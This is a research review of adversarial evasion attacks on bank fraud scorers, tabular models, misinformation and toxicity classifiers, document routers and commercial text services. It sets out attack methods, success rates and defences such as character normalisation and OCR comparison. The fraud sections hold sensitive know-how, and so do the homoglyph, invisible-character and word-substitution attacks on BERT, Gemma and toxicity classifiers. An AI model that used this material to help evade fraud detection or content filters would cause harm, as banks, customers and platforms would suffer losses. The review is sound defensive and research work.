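Cartella and colleagues also tried to hide the changes from staff. They assumed that a reviewer would look at ten of the twenty fields, and penalized changes to those fields more heavily. This reduced the number of such fields that one attack altered across the 82 applications from 592 to 214, or from about seven per application to fewer than three. No real reviewers took part, so it isn't clear whether they would have missed the changes.

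### Stealing from bank accounts

Carminati and colleagues measured the money stolen as well as the attack's success rate, because missing a fraud of 15,000 euros costs the bank more than missing one of 50. They used real transfers from a banking group and added artificial frauds designed with its experts.

The attacker has infected a customer's computer or stolen the login details, and can see a month of past transfers and send new ones. The attacker chooses the amount and time of each transfer. The attacker also has a substitute model trained on older transfers from the same bank. A program proposes transfers at suitable times, computes the history features each would produce, and sends only those that the substitute labels legitimate. The bank flags the 1% of transfers with the highest scores, because its staff can inspect only about that many.

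The table compares two plans. The attacker tries to send 20 transfers of 2,500 euros from each of 80 accounts in the first, and 5 transfers of 15,000 euros from each of 320 accounts in the second. "Evaded" is the share of submitted frauds that the bank missed, and "accounts caught" is the share of accounts where it detected at least one fraud.

| Bank's model | Recall on ordinary frauds | 20 × €2,500: evaded | Accounts caught | Stolen | 5 × €15,000: evaded | Accounts caught | Stolen |
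|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% | 93% | €0.65m | 62% | 68% | €8.1m |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80% | 69% | €1.3m | 87% | 26% | €13.4m |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 54% | 100% | €0.34m | 84% | 36% | €11.8m |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% | 44% | €1.6m | 88% | 22% | €14.0m |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100% | 0% | €2.3m | 98% | 5% | €16.2m |
| Banksealer | 11.5% | 95% | 6% | €2.1m | 75% | 26% | €11.7m |

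(The active-learning model combines an anomaly detector with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback. Logistic regression adds up weighted fields, much like the spam filter worked by hand earlier.)

The evasion rate can be a poor guide to losses. Under the first plan, the attacker submitted transfers worth about 2.3 million euros. The evasion rate against the random forest was 63%, but the attacker got only 0.65 million euros, or 28% of the money. The rate is an average over accounts, so an account with one submitted transfer counts as much as an account with twenty.

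The attacker made more money with larger transfers, partly because the second plan aimed for 24 million euros in total and the first for only 4 million. But against the random forest, the attacker also got a larger share of the target with the second plan (34%) than with the first (16%).

The alarming results for Banksealer, the system the bank used, mostly reflect poor detection. It missed 88.5% of ordinary synthetic frauds before any attack, a higher rate than the 75% that evaded it under the second plan. The researchers had kept the bank's own settings, which mainly treated transfers from abroad as suspicious.

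Knowing more about the bank's system made little difference until the attacker knew everything. An attacker with a perfect copy of the random forest could avoid detection completely, but had to send fewer transfers. Under the second plan, this yielded 7.7 million euros, slightly less than the 8.1 million from the black-box attack, though an attacker who fears arrest may still prefer the safer option.

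The abstract gives evasion rates from 60% to 100%, but the black-box results in the paper go as low as 54%, or 45% when the attacker has the bank's own training data. Both datasets came from the same bank, so a substitute model trained on another bank's transfers might work less well.

### Trying altered records on another model

Cartella and colleagues also attacked a fraud system in everyday use, which they do not identify. They altered 44 fraud cases using a substitute model, then submitted them to the system. It gave 35 of them a lower score than the originals, but automatically accepted only 6, or 13.6%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 27%. They don't report how many of the 44 the system would have accepted unaltered. Their laboratory attacks had a 100% success rate, which suggests that success depends heavily on access to the real model.

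Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a much higher transfer rate in *Foe for Fraud*. They had full access to a logistic regression model trained on the public card data, and reduced its recall from 0.92 to 0.56. They then took 36 altered frauds that this model had missed and ran them through a random forest trained on the same data, which missed 34 of them (94%).

The 94% counts only the frauds that the attack had already disguised from the first model. The fall in recall implies that the attack disguised about 39% of the frauds that model had caught, so only about 37% would have got past both models. The changes also weren't realistic. The attack shifted all 30 fields by 2.2, and 28 of these are anonymised mixtures of the original fields. A thief can spend 17.53 instead of 19.73, as in one of the paper's examples, but can't shift 28 mixtures by chosen amounts at the same time. A random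 shift of the same size might also have fooled the forest, so the experiment needed one as a control.

Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, tested models that read a customer's whole payment history. The customer can't rewrite old purchases but can make new ones, so their most realistic attacks add a few purchases to the end of the history. Two of the models predicted the customer's age group, one predicted whether the customer would leave the bank, and one predicted whether the customer would default on a loan, but none was built to detect fraud.

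Adding six purchases to a customer's history, which averaged 268 transactions, changed the loan-default model's prediction for 56% of customers. Adding four purchases changed the two age models' predictions for 53% and 81% of customers. The paper says that about two changes are enough to fool a model at least 80% of the time, but in its black-box results this holds for only one of the four datasets. The figures count every changed prediction, including those that made reliable borrowers look risky.

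Each substitute was the same type of network as the model under attack. In a test where the types differed, adding six purchases changed the default model's answer for only 36% of customers. A separate model could also distinguish altered histories from real ones with at least 99% accuracy, probably because the attack kept adding purchases from the same few kinds of shop. But Fursov and colleagues had trained this detector on the same attack, and an attacker who knew this could vary the shops.

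### Learning from approved and declined payments

A card thief usually has no system to practise on, so every query is a real payment. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack for this situation. For each payment, the attack program is given some fixed details of the card and chooses values for the fields that a thief controls. It has no access to the features that describe the past activity of the card or the shop's payment terminal. The bank then approves or declines the payment, and the program uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to make approved choices more likely next time. It also learns which values go together, such as a high amount and a luxury shop.

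The program has to balance trying new patterns against repeating ones that work, so the researchers measured its average success from the first payment onwards. They compared it with mimicry, which copies the typical values of genuine payments and, unlike the learning program, needs a sample of them in advance.

On artificial card data, the results depended greatly on the bank's model:

| What the thief controls | Bank's model | First 300 payments | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
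|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| All fields | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| No history features, and can't see them | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| No history features, and can't see them | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The last two rows are the most realistic. The random forest and the neural network had nearly the same recall on ordinary frauds, 82% and 81%, so standard tests would have shown almost no difference between them. The random forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, and the attack's average success against it reached only 28%. Against the neural network, the program found a successful pattern within 300 payments.

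The random forest did less well on the public card data. Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which fields to put out of the thief's reach, because anonymisation had removed the fields' meaning. With three quarters of the fields out of reach, the attack's average success rate over 4,000 payments was between 64% and 69% against the forest and 96% against the neural network. Putting fields out of reach therefore doesn't protect every random forest, and it matters which fields they are. All the datasets had equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, unlike real payment data, and this may also have affected the models.

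### Free text in a claim or transfer

Many records include text, such as the description of an accident in an insurance claim. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a fraud model trained to keep its scores stable when amounts, times or the narrative text change. This is a defence that uses the model's gradients to choose the changes, so it doesn't measure how often a claimant could avoid detection by rewording a description.

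Tests of such a model should change the text alone, the other fields alone, and then both. If rewording "the car rolled into the wall" as "the vehicle struck the wall" gets a claim approved, the insurer's checks on amounts and dates did not stop the attack. The text must also match the rest of the record, so an attack can't describe a collision at night if the claim gives the time as noon.

### How much random changes achieve

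Research on tabular data extends well beyond fraud. Kazoom and colleagues mention two broad sources from 2025. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* is a systematic review that includes transfer attacks and attacks that use few queries. The benchmark *TabAttackBench* compares attacks with and without access to the model, and with and without limits on how much they change the input.

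Tabular foundation models, which developers train on many tables in advance, are a newer target. To make a prediction, such a model reads a set of labelled rows along with the new row, instead of training on the user's data. In June 2025, Djilani and colleagues tested targeted attacks on these models, assuming the labelled rows were sound.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, and XGBoost, all trained or prompted to recognise malicious network traffic. For each victim, they trained a small neural network to imitate its scores, used that substitute to prepare altered rows, and tried those rows on the victim. They then tested the victim on rows changed at random within the same limits, a control that the fraud studies above mostly lack.

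On one dataset, the attack fooled TabICL 35 percentage points more often than noise did when each field could move by up to 0.05 standard deviations. At a limit of 0.5, noise fooled the model nearly as often as the attack did, with a gap of only 0.6 points. On the second dataset, the gap was 0.1 points at the smallest limit and 51 points at the largest. At the largest limit on that dataset, the attack fooled XGBoost 65% of the time and noise fooled it 26% of the time.

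The noise was probably a little too weak as a control. It moved each field by a random amount up to the limit, averaging half the limit, while attacks of this kind tend to move many fields by the full limit. A stricter control would move every field as far as the attack did, but in a random direction.

Nassiri and colleagues warn that their altered rows may not match any traffic an attacker could send, because the attack could change every field and ignored the links between fields. Restricting the changes doesn't fully solve this. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), another study of network attacks, kept values non-negative, counts whole and categories fixed, and never let retransmitted bytes exceed total bytes, but it notes that the altered records might still be impossible to produce on a real network. It also notes that a model that labelled everything an attack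 would look perfectly robust, so a test has to report false alarms too.

### Whether fraud detection is especially exposed

Fraudsters write part of the record that the model scores. How much that helps them depends on which fields the model relies on. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, changing the fields that borrowers control was enough to change thousands of loan decisions, while changing the fields that a thief controls affected only a handful of decisions on online payments. A bank can roughly estimate its own exposure by shuffling the thief-controlled fields among payments and measuring how far recall falls.

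A thief also finds out at once whether a payment went through. Approval or refusal reveals less than a score, but it was enough for the learning program to beat a neural network within 300 payments. The payment doesn't have to look natural because, as Lunghi and colleagues note, investigators see only the few payments that the system ranks as most suspicious.

The rarity of fraud limits how strict a bank can be. The logistic regression model that Fok and colleagues attacked caught 92% of frauds before the attack, but only 17% of its alarms were correct, so it flagged about five honest payments for every fraud it caught. Lowering the cut-off to catch disguised frauds would block even more honest customers. In the bank-transfer experiment, the attacker's transfers could look unusual as long as they stayed out of the most suspicious 1%.

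Labels often arrive late because a bank may not learn of a fraud until the customer reads a statement and complains. Until then, the bank records the payment as legitimate. If it retrains its model on recent approved payments, the model may learn to accept similar ones. Carminati and colleagues suggest that attackers could deliberately exploit this, using payments that evade detection to poison the training data.

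However, each attempt costs far more than a query in a typical laboratory test. Someone attacking a text classifier might try 1,000 wordings for almost nothing, but a thief can lose a card when a payment is declined. At a 28% success rate, 4,000 payments mean 2,880 refusals. Suppose a stolen card costs 20 euros, a successful payment is worth 100, and the bank blocks the card after one refusal. A thief who tries each card once loses an average of 2 euros per card at an 18% success rate and earns 8 at 28%. Even a small improvement can therefore make fraud profitable, but only for someone who can afford thousands of cards while the program learns. The bank may also retrain its model before the thief has recovered the cost.

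Hidden history features helped protect the random forest a great deal on artificial data, but they didn't protect the neural network. They are also much less useful if the attacker has access to the victim's past transactions. The attackers in the bank-transfer study had this access through malware or stolen login details. Lunghi and colleagues argue that getting such access for many victims is much harder than getting stolen card numbers.

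Human review helps only with payments that reach a reviewer, and the 6 altered frauds that got past the unnamed production system did not. But a thief who wants more than one payment has to avoid review every time. When the attacker sent up to 20 transfers from each account, the random forest missed most of them by the paper's measure, but it detected at least one transfer in 93% of the accounts. If the bank freezes the account at the first alarm, it can prevent the later losses.

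Fraud detectors are therefore most exposed to organised attackers with many cards or access to customers' accounts. A thief with a single stolen card has little chance to search for weaknesses in the detector, although one payment that gets through by chance may be enough.

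## Experiments on document classification

The sender of a document usually writes all of it, whereas a card thief controls only some of the fields that a fraud scorer reads. Other programs usually transform the document file before the classifier reads it, and each step gives the sender something else to alter.

### From file to label

A typical system works in four steps:

| Step | What the software does | What a sender can alter |
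|---|---|---|
| File | Accepts a PDF, an email or a scan | Format, layout, and whether the file holds text or only a picture of it |
| Text extraction | Copies the stored characters or, for a picture, reads them by optical character recognition (OCR) | Characters that look normal but have a different code, characters that don't show, white or tiny print, type that OCR misreads |
| Cutting to length | Keeps as much text as the model can take | What comes first, and how much harmless text precedes the rest |
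| Classification | Scores each label | Wording, and harmless text that points to another label |

A PDF stores characters along with instructions for drawing them, and the drawn page may not match the stored characters. A clerk sees the drawn page, while the classifier receives the stored characters. Some real emails also contain hidden text that exploits this difference between displayed and stored text.

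Truncating documents creates another weakness. The small recurrent network that Przybyła and colleagues tested, for instance, processes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a supplier put a two-page letter about its invoicing terms in front of a credit note, a router with the same limit would never process the words "credit note", although a clerk reading the whole document would see them. Classifying each page separately would prevent this.

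### BODEGA: one score for success and similarity

BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues' benchmark for misinformation detectors, covers inputs from single sentences to whole articles. Its four tasks are to recognise news articles from strongly partisan sources, sentences that use propaganda techniques, Twitter threads that begin with a rumour, and claims that the accompanying Wikipedia text refutes. Each task uses the labels credible and non-credible. The attack programs have access to the model's scores and can make any number of queries.

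Most tests limit how far a text may change and then count successes. BODEGA sets no limit and scores each altered text by

score = C × M × L.

C is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. M is a language model's estimate of how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1. L is 1 − e/n, where e is the number of single-character edits and n is the length of the longer of the two texts. If an attack changes the label with M = 0.8 and L = 0.95, it scores 1 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If it gets that score on half the texts and fails on the rest, its average is 0.38.

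BERT-ATTACK and Genetic had the best average scores across four models when they could start from any text. BERT-ATTACK replaces important words with suggestions from BERT, and Genetic is an evolutionary search.

| Task | Best attack | Labels changed | Meaning (M) | Characters (L) | Score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | BERT-ATTACK | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 910 |
| Rumour threads | BERT-ATTACK | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 860 |
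| Fact-checking | BERT-ATTACK | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 153 |
| Propaganda sentences | Genetic | 84% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 887 |

The combined score is low for attacks that succeed by ruining the text. A program that paraphrases whole texts changed the labels of 82% of news articles with only 12 queries each, but M was 0.09 and L was 0.02, so its score rounds to zero. But the combined score can also hide important differences between attacks. On news, BAE scored 0.36 and TextFooler 0.34, although TextFooler changed 77% of the labels and BAE only 60%. A tester should report the three parts as well as the product.

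### Whether larger models resist better

Przybyła and colleagues attacked a small recurrent network, BERT, and the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, a language model Google released in 2024. They trained the recurrent network from scratch and fine-tuned the others. The table gives the score of the best attack on each model. The first figure is for attacks that could start from any text, and the second is for attacks that started only from non-credible texts the model had classified correctly.

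| Model | News | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.39 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.41 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.44 |

The best-known finding is that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. This figure comes from the second set of fact-checking results, where the combined score rose from 0.41 for BERT to 0.52 for Gemma. It is a relative increase, so it doesn't mean that 27 more texts in every 100 evaded the classifier.

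The conclusion that larger language models are often more vulnerable also rests mainly on the second figures. By the first, the larger Gemma was harder to fool than BERT on news and propaganda, about equal on rumours, and somewhat easier to fool on fact-checking. On news it did better by both measures. Some of the gaps are small, and the propaganda test has only about 120 non-credible sentences. Size gave no reliable protection, but "often more vulnerable" is too strong as a general rule. Both Gemma models are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

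Getting propaganda or rumours classified as credible was mostly easier than causing an error in either direction, while for fact-checking it was harder. One possible reason is that only about 30% of the training texts for propaganda and rumours are non-credible, compared with half for the other two tasks, which may bias those models towards "credible" in uncertain cases. A router trained mostly on invoices could similarly be biased towards "invoice" and misclassify credit notes, an error a company would especially want to avoid.

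### What one edit does to a long text

Przybyła and colleagues also read the 20 highest-scoring altered texts for each task, all produced by BERT-ATTACK against the recurrent network. The edits changed the meaning enough to put the original label in doubt in 8 rumour threads and 5 fact-checking texts, but in only 1 news article and no propaganda sentences. One fact-checking edit turned a 1986 film into a 1987 film, which makes a true claim false. In 13 of the 20 news articles, the edits touched only a few unimportant sentences, and the rest of the article kept its slant. One of these edits moved government troops from east to south Aleppo.

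Repetition within a document can help the attacker because it preserves the true label while the attacker looks for the one sentence that changes the model's prediction. However, these were the best examples of a strong attack on the weakest model, so typical altered texts are probably worse.

### BeamAttack: keeping several versions alive

Researchers have since used BODEGA to test newer attacks. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses language models to write the altered texts, and a 2024 competition used the benchmark to score its entries. Fazla and colleagues entered an extension of BeamAttack, an attack that Zhu, Zhao and Wu published in 2023, and described the extension in full in 2025.

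A greedy search keeps only the best version after each change. Suppose the score for "complaint" starts at 0.90, and replacing one word can lower it to 0.70 (version A) or 0.75 (version B). Greedy search keeps A. If the next replacement lowers A to 0.55 but would have lowered B to 0.40, greedy search never finds the better pair. Beam search keeps both versions and finds it. The extended BeamAttack works as follows:

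1. Rank the words by importance. The program either hides each word and measures how the output changes, or uses LIME, a method that alters the text in hundreds of random ways and fits a simple model to the results.
2. Take the most important word and ask a masked language model for b replacements. Leaving the word alone and deleting it are also options.
3. Submit every resulting version and keep the k that lower the correct label's score most.
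4. Go on to the next word with each of those k versions, until h versions have changed the label.
5. Return the one closest in meaning to the original.

Each step can therefore take k × b queries. For propaganda sentences and the hardest model, Fazla and colleagues set k to 60 and b to 80, so each word could take up to 4,800 queries. That model was a version of RoBERTa trained on altered texts to make it more robust.

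| Task | Success, BERT | Queries, BERT | Success, hardened RoBERTa | Queries, hardened RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 100% | 4,328 | 100% | 4,597 |
| Propaganda sentences | 98% | 1,373 | 97% | 10,287 |
| Fact-checking | 100% | 1,391 | 100% | 499 |
| Rumour threads | 80% | 10,619 | 87% | 15,458 |
| COVID-19 posts | 98% | 2,629 | 100% | 6,491 |

The abstract gives a success rate of over 99%, but the rate across all tests, including those on a small recurrent network, was 97.16%. Most of the failures were on rumour threads.

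The hardened model looked much safer against BERT-ATTACK, which changed its labels on only 32% of propaganda sentences. BeamAttack's advantage over BERT-ATTACK is probably smaller than it appears, because BeamAttack's fact-checking texts did so badly in the human evaluation. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry from the same competition, combined several attack methods. Against the hardened model, it changed slightly fewer propaganda labels than BeamAttack (93%) but had a much better combined score (0.62 to 0.45) because its texts stayed closer to the originals.

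Fazla and colleagues write that most successful attacks changed a single word. Their counts imply about 2,350 single-word substitutions among 6,503 successes, or 36%, so unless deletions make up the difference, changing one word was the most common outcome but not the majority. In news articles, the attack replaced an average of 4.8% of the words, or about 15 words in an average article of about 314. The paper gives the average length as 1,972 words, but that is the length in characters.

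Much of the search effort also brought little benefit. On 30 propaganda sentences, increasing k from 10 to 20 raised the success rate against the hardened model from 93% to 100% and the number of queries from 531 to 1,334. Increasing k to 100 took 16,500 queries and improved only the similarity, raising the combined score from 0.47 to 0.55.

Few real senders could make thousands of attempts. Batool, Canino and colleagues, in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack on Fake News Detection Systems*, point out that repeatedly posting new versions of a text looks like spamming and would get the account blocked. They instead use a transfer attack, which submits only the finished text. BeamAttack's success rates are therefore best read as a worst case, in which the attacker has a copy of the classifier or unlimited access to it.

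### Characters that readers cannot see

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, altered the codes behind a text while leaving its appearance the same or nearly so. Computers store each character as a number under the Unicode standard, and a classifier works from the numbers. They tried four kinds of change:

- **Invisible characters**, such as a space of zero width inside a word.
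- **Look-alikes** (homoglyphs), such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one.
- **Reorderings**, which store letters in the wrong order and add control characters that make the screen show them in the right one.
- **Deletions**, which add a letter followed by a backspace.

Any of these changes can turn a word in the model's vocabulary into one outside it, much as DeepWordBug's typos did with spam, but without visibly altering the text. Adding deletion characters to "You are a coward and a fool" lowered a classifier's toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%.

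The attack program keeps 32 candidate versions of each text and improves them over at most ten rounds, so it needs roughly 350 queries per text. Boucher and colleagues allowed up to five changes to each text.

One set of untargeted attacks modified 250 toxic sentences to evade IBM's open toxicity classifier. Look-alike characters, reorderings and deletions cut the classifier's performance by up to 75%, while invisible characters had no effect, probably because the tokenizer discards them. In another untargeted test, on 500 sentence pairs, a RoBERTa model that judges whether one sentence follows from another lost much of its accuracy after a single change.

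The targeted test used 100 sentence pairs and tried to produce each of the model's three labels in turn. One of the three was always the label the model already gave, so a third of the runs succeeded without any change. With five changes, the best technique succeeded in 80.0% of all runs using scores and 79.6% using labels alone. Excluding the runs that needed no change, the rates are about 70% and 69%. A test on a classifier with six emotion labels has the same flaw. Its best rate was 79.2%, or about 75% for labels the model didn't already give.

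These rates are high for a targeted attack, and hiding the scores made almost no difference. But the targeted and untargeted results can't be compared directly, because Boucher and colleagues used different numbers of texts and different measures of success. TextAttack now includes a ready-made version of the attack with both goals, so a tester could compare them on the same seeds.

### Later tests of look-alike and invisible characters

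An altered character can't fool a classifier if another program removes it first. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent altered text messages to an Android phone and an iPhone, ten of each kind by each route. Invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact, but reorderings did not, because the messaging app corrupted the control character while the sender was composing the message. A document passes through more programs than a text message does, so a tester should send altered files through the company's real intake software instead of pasting text straight into the model.

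Salman and colleagues tested phone apps, online services and 11 open models, and found all of them vulnerable to altered messages. Several were already weak at detecting ordinary spam, and even the best open model missed 9.4% of it. Most of the better ones were small BERT-type models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest language models.

They also trained their own detectors on altered messages and tested them on kinds of change left out of training. The protection carried over almost completely to similar changes, such as from one kind of typo to another, but the detectors were still substantially weaker against look-alikes. Combining differently built models helped more. The most robust rule flagged a message if any one model classified it as spam, but it also raised more false alarms. If three models each flag 1% of honest messages and their mistakes are unrelated, the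 rule flags about 3%. A router has no single "spam" label, but it could send a document to a clerk whenever its models disagree.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), a study of exam questions, notes that the most popular large language models often recognise a look-alike character and restore the original. They still fail on some substitutes, including a variant of the digit 7 that people read easily but Gemini could not identify. The study concerns answering questions, so it doesn't show how often such a character would change a document's label. A misread digit in an order number could do harm even if the document was labelled correctly.

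### Attacks on pictures of documents

Some systems classify a page from its image, without extracting the text. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023) tested two such models at the French bank Crédit Agricole. The models sorted black-and-white scans into 16 categories, such as email, advertisement and news article. All the attacks were untargeted and used the same 1,000 pages.

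The table gives accuracy when no pixel could change by more than 0.02, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. The "hardened" models were trained on altered images. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may remove an attacker's changes.

| Model | No attack | Full access | Scores only | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 90.8% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 83.6% |
| EfficientNet with JPEG | 86.8% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 72.0% |
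| EfficientNet, hardened | 89.0% | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| ResNet | 89.0% | 0.3% | 39.7% | 80.8% |
| ResNet with JPEG | 86.1% | 5.8% | 47.9% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, hardened | 87.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% | 86.3% |

When the attacker could see the model's scores, the attack succeeded on about 97% of the pages that the undefended EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 55% of those that ResNet had. The transfer attacks succeeded on only 8% or 9%, even though the attacker had the target model's training data. An outside sender is in the weaker position because they see no scores.

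JPEG compression is an unreliable defence. With it, EfficientNet kept 78.8% accuracy under one full-access attack but only 6.7% under a close variant. Compression also made transfer attacks more effective. Hardening worked against every attack that Fronteau and colleagues tried and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two points, a much better result than retraining has given for text. The full-access attacks resemble the one used in training, but the score-based attack works differently, so the protection doesn't seem to depend on having seen the same method.

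The attacks changed the 240-pixel-high image that the model takes as input. A real sender would submit a full-size page and have to predict how the company's software shrinks it. At 240 pixels high, a page has about 20 dots per inch, too few to make ordinary print legible, so the model must rely mainly on layout. Rewording a credit note would therefore hardly affect the model's output, but copying the layout of an invoice might. If the company used both an image model and a text model, the sender would have to fool both at once.

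### Whether document classification is especially exposed

The strongest reason for concern is that the sender controls the input. A fraud scorer can use payment history that a thief cannot change, but a router that reads only the document has no such evidence. The company can add evidence that doesn't depend on the document's wording, for example by checking whether the sender has an open order for the amount claimed.

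Longer documents give an attacker more places to edit, but the effect of length varies. BERT-ATTACK changed the labels of 90% of BODEGA's news articles and 72% of its propaganda sentences, but only 62% of its rumour threads, which are much longer than the sentences. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread gives its own hint about credibility, so the attacker has to alter many of them. In Lepekhin and Sharoff's genre study, TextFooler had to change far more words in legal documents than in reviews, possibly for a similar reason. A credit note identifiable by its title, negative total and reference to an earlier invoice is harder to disguise than one identifiable only by its title, provided that the model uses all three.

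The gap between the page and the extracted text is easier to close. Software can normalise characters before classification by

1. removing characters of zero width;
2. carrying out backspaces and putting reordered text in the order the screen shows;
3. replacing each look-alike with the common letter it resembles.

The third step is the hardest. Boucher and colleagues call a complete mapping a daunting task, because Unicode had 143,859 characters when they wrote. Deleting unfamiliar letters doesn't work, since "refund" with a Cyrillic look-alike for "u" would become "refnd", which the model still wouldn't recognise. Normalising can also damage legitimate text, such as Persian words spelled with a zero-width character or a Greek supplier's name written in Greek letters.

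A more general defence is to render the page as an image, read it with OCR, and classify the resulting text. In a test on machine translation, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most attacks that used look-alikes. It also lowered the quality score for ordinary translations by 6.2%. But *When Vision Fails* (2023) shows that Unicode changes, including added accents and other marks, can fool OCR systems and models that read text as images.

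Comparing the extracted text with the OCR output, instead of replacing one with the other, avoids some of those drawbacks. A hidden paragraph stands out because it is missing from the OCR output. A few look-alike characters don't stand out, because if OCR misreads 1% of characters, an unaltered letter of 2,000 characters already has 20 mismatches. Searching for words that mix alphabets would catch many of these characters with less computation. None of these checks detects an attack that rewrites visible sentences in ordinary letters.

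If a company receives 5,000 documents a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to review each, reviewing them all takes about 42 hours, or more than five eight-hour shifts. Checking a random 2% would miss any particular altered document 98% of the time. Reviewing every document that triggers a large payment is far more useful, and there may be only a few dozen of those.

The strongest protection for document systems may be how little feedback senders get. Unlike a card thief, a supplier may wait weeks for a reaction and never find out which label a document received. Without a good substitute model, the supplier therefore can't run a search like BeamAttack's, but can still use tricks that need no search, such as hidden text or a page of harmless text at the front. Document classifiers thus seem more exposed than fraud scorers to simple, prepared alterations and less exposed to attacks that learn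 from the system's answers. A public upload page that shows the assigned label at once would remove that advantage.

### Why many labels make the target matter

A misinformation detector has two labels, so any error on a false story lets the story through. A document router may have dozens of labels, and most of its errors only cause delay. With 16 labels, there are 240 ways to mistake one label for another, and perhaps five of them could cost the company serious money.

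An untargeted success rate can then overstate or understate the risk. Suppose an attack gets 90% of credit notes mislabelled, but nearly all of them as "statement of account", which a clerk reads anyway, and only 3% as "invoice". The 90% rate greatly overstates the financial harm from that attack. But a supplier who targets "invoice" from the start may succeed far more often than 3% of the time, because the untargeted search was not optimised for that label. Of the experiments in this section, only those of Boucher and colleagues targeted a chosen label among more than two, and their classifiers had three or six labels.

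The attacker also chooses the target label by what happens to a document once it is classified. If documents labelled "invoice" are checked against the order book but those labelled "expense claim under 200 euros" are paid without a check, a dishonest sender will aim for the second label, even if it is harder to reach. A tester should start by listing the labels that trigger an action without human review, and run a targeted test for each.

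## Evidence from deployed systems and real attackers

Most of the attacks described so far ran on models that researchers had trained or downloaded themselves. Evidence about working systems comes from three kinds of source, and each leaves something out:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' tests of live services | Whether an attack works on a product in use | Whether anyone would do it for gain |
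| Incident records and threat reports | What some attackers have done | How common it is, since undetected attacks are missing |
| Practitioners' accounts and surveys | What staff have noticed, and how much access outsiders get | What staff have missed |

### Tests of commercial text services

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, attacked nine online services that label reviews as positive or negative, along with three that detect toxic comments. Their program used the services' scores. It found the most influential sentences, then the most influential words in them, and tried five small edits on each word, such as a typo, a look-alike character or a related word. The attacks were untargeted. The table shows seven of the results, the first four on IMDB film reviews and the rest on comments from Wikipedia:

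| Service | Accuracy before | Success rate | Words changed | Success after spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Google Perspective (toxicity) | 98.7% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| ParallelDots (toxicity) | 72.4% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 40.3% |
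| Aylien (toxicity) | 74.5% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 42.7% |

Readers gave the original label to 94.9% of a sample of altered texts and correctly labelled 95.5% of unaltered texts, so most of the successful attacks seem to be valid.

The results tables omit the number of texts sent to each service, and the samples may have been small because free use was limited. The services were still clearly vulnerable, since even 50 successes in 50 attempts would suggest a true success rate of at least 94%. Small differences between services may be due to chance.

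The spelling checker made a big difference, but the attack wasn't designed to evade it. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the edits that replaced one word with another, so an attacker who expected a spelling checker could rely more on those edits.

Li and colleagues also altered texts to fool their own models and sent them to the four large sentiment services, where between 14.5% and 39.5% succeeded. Some of these successes may be ordinary classification errors. Azure had the highest rate, on short film-review sentences from MR, but it mislabelled 32.5% of those sentences before any attack. Unless Li and colleagues first removed the sentences that Azure already got wrong, the alterations added little to its error rate.

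In *TextDecepter*, Saxena (2020) attacked Google's sentiment service using only the labels it returned. Accuracy on the MR movie-review dataset fell from 76.4% to 16.7% (16.6% in the results table), so the attack succeeded on about 78% of the reviews the service had classified correctly. It changed 10.2% of the words and used about 110 queries per review. One successful edit changed "strange and beautiful film" to "strange and resplendent film".

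The program submits parts of a longer text separately to get more information from labels. If a synonym changes the label of one sentence, the program can keep that synonym even if the label of the whole text hasn't changed yet.

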